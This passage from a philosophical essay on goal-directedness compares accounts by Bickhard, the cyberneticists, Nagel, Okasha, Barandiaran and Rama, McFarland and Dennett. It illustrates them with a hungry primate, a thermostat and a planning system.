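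Hunger has helped animals to eat, keep up their energy and survive, and its function could be any of these. This is a problem for anyone who derives what a state represents from its function. "Food" is a reasonable choice for what hunger represents, but the history of selection doesn't obviously single it out. An experimenter could learn more by offering animals a source of energy that they don't eat, or food that provides no energy, and seeing which they learn to work for.

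### A goal with no content

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard thinks a system can have a goal without representing anything. On his account, a goal can be an internal condition that switches processing. The system keeps trying until the condition is met, then moves on to something else. For example, low blood sugar might keep an animal feeding until its blood sugar rises. The switch responds to blood sugar, but it doesn't have to represent blood sugar, food, or the animal having eaten enough.

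Bickhard wants a notion of a goal that doesn't require representing an outcome, because he uses goals to explain representation. Roughly, he thinks that a system represents its surroundings by anticipating what would happen if it interacted with them in various ways. These anticipations can turn out to be wrong, and the system can use them to choose between interactions, but only if it has a goal. If having a goal required representing an outcome, his explanation would be circular.

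Bickhard's goals do less than an outcome goal and slightly more than a gate. A gate, such as a ban on going to the ground after dark, can open and close whether or not the animal's behaviour has worked. Bickhard's condition checks the result of what the system has done, although the system may not represent the result it is checking for. Papineau could accept this description of the mechanism and still say that the switch represents food, because of what it was selected to do. He and Bickhard would then disagree about what representation is, rather than about how the animal works.

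### The threatened primate again

None of these views implies that the primate will shake the tree when it faces a predator and has nothing to throw. They differ on what the primate already has and what it lacks.

On Papineau's account, the frightened primate already has a goal. Fear is a drive too, and its function is to keep the animal safe, so the primate represents safety as an outcome. But it can't combine its information about throwing with its information about shaking. Natural selection could supply the connection in two separate parts. Ancestors that met predators might have passed on a desire for apples when threatened, and ancestors that went hungry might have passed on a disposition to shake trees when they desired apples. A primate with both would shake the tree at the sight of a predator, even if none of its ancestors had done so.

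Millikan's account suggests that the fear of a primate that throws apples at a predator might be a pushmi-pullyu state, with contents such as "predator over there" and "throw over there". This works as long as there are apples within reach. When there aren't, the primate can't keep "predator gone" as an aim while it looks for something to throw. To have that aim, it would also need to represent the predator's absence. Millikan thinks some animals may have no negation in their representations. Such an animal could calm down when the predator left without ever representing that it was gone.

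If Artiga is right, the planning primate's goal must also have some descriptive content. The difference between the planner and the stranded primate would then have to lie in what the rest of the brain can do with the state, not in whether the state is a pure goal or a pushmi-pullyu.

Sterelny would presumably say that the stranded primate has only a drive and needs a preference. A preference in Spurrett's sense might be enough to save it. If it compares the values of throwing, running and climbing, it can see that throwing is worth nothing without an apple and run instead. It still wouldn't shake the tree unless shaking had acquired a value in the presence of predators.

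Butlin's argument is about hunger, but if fear works in a similar way, the primate could be terrified without desiring that the predator leave. Matthen might treat fear differently from hunger, because he thinks emotions leave the choice of response more open, whereas hunger directly motivates eating. Fear of that kind would allow the primate to shake the tree, but the primate would still have to know that shaking it would help.

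On Bickhard's view, the primate can have the goal of ending its alarm without representing the predator's departure. If it has no apples to throw, the alarm continues, and the primate may try one behaviour after another until one ends the alarm. It might shake the tree, find apples at its feet and throw them, but only by luck.

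## Whether steering without a represented outcome is goal-directed

If low blood sugar keeps an animal eating until the level rises, the animal works much like a heating system that runs only while a room is too cold. Neither has to predict the effects of its actions, but both steer towards a particular result and correct for disturbances. Philosophers and scientists have argued since at least the 1940s about whether this makes a system goal-directed.

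### Feedback as purpose

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought that steering of this kind was purposeful. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, helped start cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They defined "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and called it active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that the object corrects its behaviour according to how far it is from the goal.

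A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, although someone made it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't lead to any final condition. A snake striking at a frog is less clear. The strike is too fast for the snake to correct, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class it as behaviour without feedback. But they also write that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. If so, the strike is purposeful only if seeing the frog beforehand counts as feedback.

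Feedback can also increase the error it is meant to correct. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold, and its heating and cooling system makes every correction 2.5 times as large as needed. The system warms the room by 10 degrees, leaving it 6 degrees too warm, then cools it by 15 degrees, leaving it 9 degrees too cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such errors to the movements of people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a person lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A system that predicted the result of each correction could choose a smaller correction.

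Some of the behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues call teleological involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The cat needs to predict only the mouse's path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target must also predict the stone's path. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat this extra prediction as one more step in complexity, but it also means that the thrower is predicting the effects of an action, which an outcome goal requires. So having an outcome goal would be one way of being purposeful on their account, but not the only way.

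Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that under their definition, a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper. A more important limitation here is that they classified objects by behavior and deliberately ignored internal workings, so a planner and a primate with well-designed gates would be in the same class if they behaved alike.

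### What a thermostat compares

A thermostat fits the definition of teleological behaviour, though it isn't among the examples in the 1943 paper. When set to 20 degrees, it turns the heater on if the room is colder and off if it is warmer.

A thermostat is in some ways just a gate. "Heat when the room is below 20" has the same form as "shake when hungry", and heating removes the cold as feeding removes hunger. But the set-point also specifies the result that heating should produce, in the same units as the thermometer reading. Turning the dial to 23 is enough to make the room warmer. The primate has no such setting for apples. Its hunger threshold is arguably a set-point too, but for hunger rather than for anything in the tree.

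Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room falls to 19 degrees, the air conditioner comes on and makes it colder, so the thermostat keeps it on. The thermostat compares the set-point with the present temperature, but never with the temperature that heating or cooling would produce. A planner with the same target and a correct model of its actions would leave the air conditioner off. The thermostat normally works because whoever installed it knew that heaters warm rooms, much as the designer of a compiled plan knows what the actions do.

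Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* proposes a test that a thermostat passes easily. An animal has a goal if it reliably does whatever would soon achieve that goal, if it physically can. For example, an animal whose goal is to eat will kill or climb when doing so leads to eating. A thermostat controls only a heater, so it can hardly use the wrong means. If it could also open the blinds to let in winter sun, it would fail the test unless someone had connected the blinds to the set-point too. A planner could use the blinds as soon as its action model included them.

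### The ball in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a more general version of the cybernetic view. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that it relies on two properties. A system is persistent if it adjusts when something pushes it away from the goal state, and plastic if it can reach that state from different starting points or by different routes. The system that keeps human blood at about 90% water has both. If the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

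But a ball in a bowl has both properties too. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if nudged. Hardly anyone thinks the ball has a goal. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry made a related point in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), that a body that slows and stops has no more been moving for the sake of stopping than for the sake of any other later moment in its motion.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball as passive because gravity and whoever pushed it supply all the energy. But they also class a soaring bird as passive, since it uses the energy of the moving air. This test excludes too much, because it implies that a vulture gliding down to a carcass has no purpose.

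Nagel tried adding a condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau considers several versions of this condition and finds a problem with each:

| What the condition requires | Problem |
|---|---|
| Two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| Two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
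| Those two forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they balance one against the other |
| The same, except for any balance that the system's own structure creates | The ball passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

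Nagel's example for the last version was the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. If someone disconnects it, the engine can run at any speed regardless of what the governor does. The steady speed depends on how the parts are connected and not just on the laws of nature, but the same is true of the ball and the bowl. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goal-directedness without reference to value.

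*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) instead defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. A far-from-equilibrium attractor lasts only while energy flows through the system. This definition excludes the ball, which needs no energy to stay at the bottom, and includes a heated room in winter. It might also include a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a draught, depending on how much disturbance the definition requires a system to withstand.

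### Looking for something that isn't there

Accounts based on what a system reaches also have trouble when there is nothing to reach. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming towards the stream where it was born, which has since dried up. The salmon still seems to have a goal, but it can't reach the stream or get signals from it to correct its course.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar problem for a method that measures goal-directedness by how well an agent's behaviour matches the best way of achieving a goal. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No strategy can succeed, so all are equally good, and a mouse that searches each corridor in turn gets the same score as one that wanders at random.

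We can explain the salmon's behaviour by saying that it would have led the salmon to the stream if the stream had still been there. An observer could test the same kind of explanation for the mouse by putting cheese in the maze. Okasha accepts that appealing to hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it is better to appeal directly to what happens inside the system.

A search for something that has never existed, such as a lost city of gold, is harder to explain. An explorer might take the same route to look for a fountain of youth, and neither she nor her ancestors can have learned the route by succeeding. We could ask what she would do if there were a golden city, but she would presumably stop there because she has one in mind. It is difficult to see what could replace a representation for goals like this.

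### Goals without a representation

We can keep the idea behind persistence and plasticity by saying that they describe one kind of goal-directedness among others. Some philosophers call this kind "implicit" and treat it as purely causal. "Explicit" goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal state.

Suppose a living primate throws apples at a predator and adjusts its aim as the predator moves, while a clockwork primate throws apples at a fixed spot where the predator happens to be standing. Both might hit the predator, but only the living primate's throws vary in a way that keeps the result the same. This difference is real even if nothing in either primate represents the result.

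*Goal Directedness* draws the same distinction for AI agents. Some agents have a function that generates goals and an algorithm that plans how to reach them. Others represent no goal but are still implicitly goal-directed, because they have learned a policy that makes their environment converge on certain states.

An implicit goal can also differ from a behaviour's evolutionary function. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which an experimenter can check with artificial lights, but that the movement's function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, plankton under a misleading lamp could keep the light constant while losing the benefit the behaviour evolved to provide.

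Supporters of implicit goal-directedness still need a causal condition that excludes the ball. But the concept lets them explain why a thermostat's behaviour looks purposeful without arguing that the thermostat represents something.

### Goals that belong to the organism

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, agree that goals needn't be represented, but they don't think every attractor is a goal. If every attractor were a goal, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also usually disappear once an agent achieves them, whereas an attractor such as the bottom of the bowl stays where it is.

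Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in self-maintenance. A living body depends on its parts to keep one another working. They think that an animal's habits form a similar network, and that keeping this network going is the animal's most general goal. More specific goals are temporary attractors that organize its behaviour, while a prohibition is a "repellor" that steers behaviour away from something.

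For behaviour to be directed at a goal, the goal has to shape it from beginning to end. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it, but when she bends down to pick it up, her movement is directed at getting it. She must be able to compensate for disturbances or try another method if something blocks her. Success or failure must also affect what she does next. If she fails, she might adjust her method, try a different one, or give up and do something that fits her other goals. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle does none of these things.

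Barandiaran and Rama apply this to the A-not-B error, a mistake that babies make at about 8 to 12 months old. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby searches at A again.

Barandiaran and Rama say that the baby's goal is the toy, and that the habit of going to A interferes with it. If the goal were wherever the baby's behaviour led, the baby would have succeeded by reaching A. Babies look at other people more just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find something. Some experimenters have told Barandiaran and Rama that babies sometimes go straight from A to B, though there is little published evidence of this. The findings support the idea that babies want the toy, but not that they want it without representing it.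 A baby with an outcome goal and an outdated belief about where the toy is could make the same mistake.

On this account, a machine can be goal-directed in the limited sense that it moves towards an end its designer or user has chosen. It isn't "genuinely teleological", because its success or failure doesn't affect any organization it is maintaining. This applies to a planning program as much as to a thermostat. Rosenblueth and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, since they thought the same broad classes of behaviour applied to machines and living things.

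### Three things biologists might mean

Okasha argues that biologists attribute goals in three contexts. In the first, they describe processes that reliably reach an endpoint, such as a tadpole developing into a frog. In the study of animal minds, they ask whether an animal acts because of something like beliefs and desires. In evolutionary biology, they may treat an animal as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. A biologist might say, without meaning it literally, that a mother rat kills deformed pups because she knows they would die anyway and would rather save her energy.

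An insect flying towards light counts as goal-directed in the first context, but researchers who study animal minds use the same insect as an example of behaviour that isn't goal-directed. Two biologists could therefore seem to disagree about the insect even though they agree on all the facts.

Okasha doubts that the processes in the first context have much in common. Knowing how salmon find their streams doesn't help explain how salamanders regrow their limbs. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought an evolved program guided all such processes, but Okasha considers that a metaphor at best, because how genes act depends so much on their surroundings. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner representation of the endpoint that helps bring it about. If there isn't one, these processes may belong together only because people tend to see purposes in them.

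In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a book-length debate among six scientists and philosophers, the ethologist David McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal at all. According to Okasha, McFarland even thought that people's belief in their own goals was a delusion produced by natural selection.

McFarland nevertheless drew a useful distinction between three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system recognizes the goal when it gets there, or at least changes its behaviour, but its circumstances largely determine how it gets there. A goal-seeking system, such as the ball, tends towards a goal it doesn't represent. A goal-directed system explicitly represents its goal, and that representation guides its behaviour. The primate that stops shaking trees once it is full seems to be goal-achieving, and the planner is goal-directed. The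 thermostat is goal-directed only if its set-point counts as an explicit representation. McFarland's definition of a goal-directed system doesn't require it to predict anything.

### Whether the observer supplies the goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there is no sharp line between a system that really has beliefs and desires and one that behaves as if it had them. His test is whether it is useful to take the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

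Rajcic and Søgaard go further. They think a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system. Several models that attribute different goals to the system might all predict it well, in which case none is uniquely correct. They also doubt that a goal has to be entirely inside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, without representing it as cheese.

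Bedau rejects the idea that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in it. On that view, an undiscovered animal would have no goals, and a ball would acquire one if someone cared where it stopped. These are good objections to that view, but they don't apply as well to Dennett's. A model could fit an undiscovered animal even if nobody ever used the model. And although "the ball wants to reach the bottom" predicts where the ball will stop, physics predicts this at least as well.

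Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals from networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode their goals directly, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. But they admit that the result might be due to the type of classifier they used. Sorting data also isn't the same as having an outcome to bring about. Giving each network examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

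A more general reply is that two systems that behave alike in ordinary conditions may behave differently when an experimenter changes those conditions in the right way. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt other animals and can take long detours to reach them. They seem to study the route before setting out, and they keep going when the prey is out of sight. But experiments showed that at each moment they choose a direction by a simple rule based on whether they can see horizontal lines. An observer who thought they were planning would make the wrong prediction if someone rearranged those lines.

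This shows that some models fit only because nobody has yet tested the cases where they fail. It doesn't refute Dennett, who would advise the observer to use a different model. Experiments that change the activity inside a neural network are also meant to find cases where a model fails, though they can't settle which of the mechanisms they reveal should be called a "goal".

### Three systems compared

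Applied to the gated primate, the thermostat and the planner, the main accounts give these answers to the question of whether the system is goal-directed:

| Account | Gated primate | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues' "teleological" behaviour | If feedback guides it | Yes | If feedback guides it |
| Persistence and plasticity | As far as its repertoire allows | Yes | If it can replan |
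| Representation of the goal state | Only if its drives represent outcomes | If the set-point is a representation | Yes |
| Barandiaran and Rama | If failure affects what it does next | Only towards an end that people chose | An animal, yes; a program, only towards an end that people chose |
| Dennett | If treating it as an agent helps | The same, though this adds little | Yes, in most cases |

A planner that works out its actions and then carries them out without observing the results gets no feedback. On the 1943 definition, this makes it less teleological than a thermostat, although it represents its goal and has predicted the effects of every step.

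Most of the disagreement about the thermostat is about how to use the word "goal". Someone who thinks the thermostat has a goal and someone who doesn't can agree about everything it does. Both will predict that it heats a room to the temperature set on the dial, and that it makes a cold room colder if an electrician connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

A disagreement about which mechanism a system has is different, because it leads to different predictions:

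| What changes | Gated primate | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Has no target to change | Follows the new set-point | Makes a new plan |
| The usual action now has the opposite effect | Carries on until new experience changes the habit | Carries on and makes things worse | Stops once its action model is correct |
| A different action would now work | Ignores it unless its gate happens to be open | Ignores it unless someone connects it | Uses it once it is in the action model |

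In disagreeing with the cyberneticists, Barandiaran and Rama make a prediction that gives experimenters something to look for. They expect genuinely teleological behaviour to show "pink noise", a pattern of fluctuations in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. Without a prediction like this, the disagreement would look like another one about words. An engineer could copy a primate's control system into a robot that doesn't have to keep itself alive, and if the two behaved alike in every test, calling only the primate's behaviour teleological wouldn't help to predict anything. But finding pink noise wouldn't be enough to identify a goal, because ordinary electronic components produce it too.
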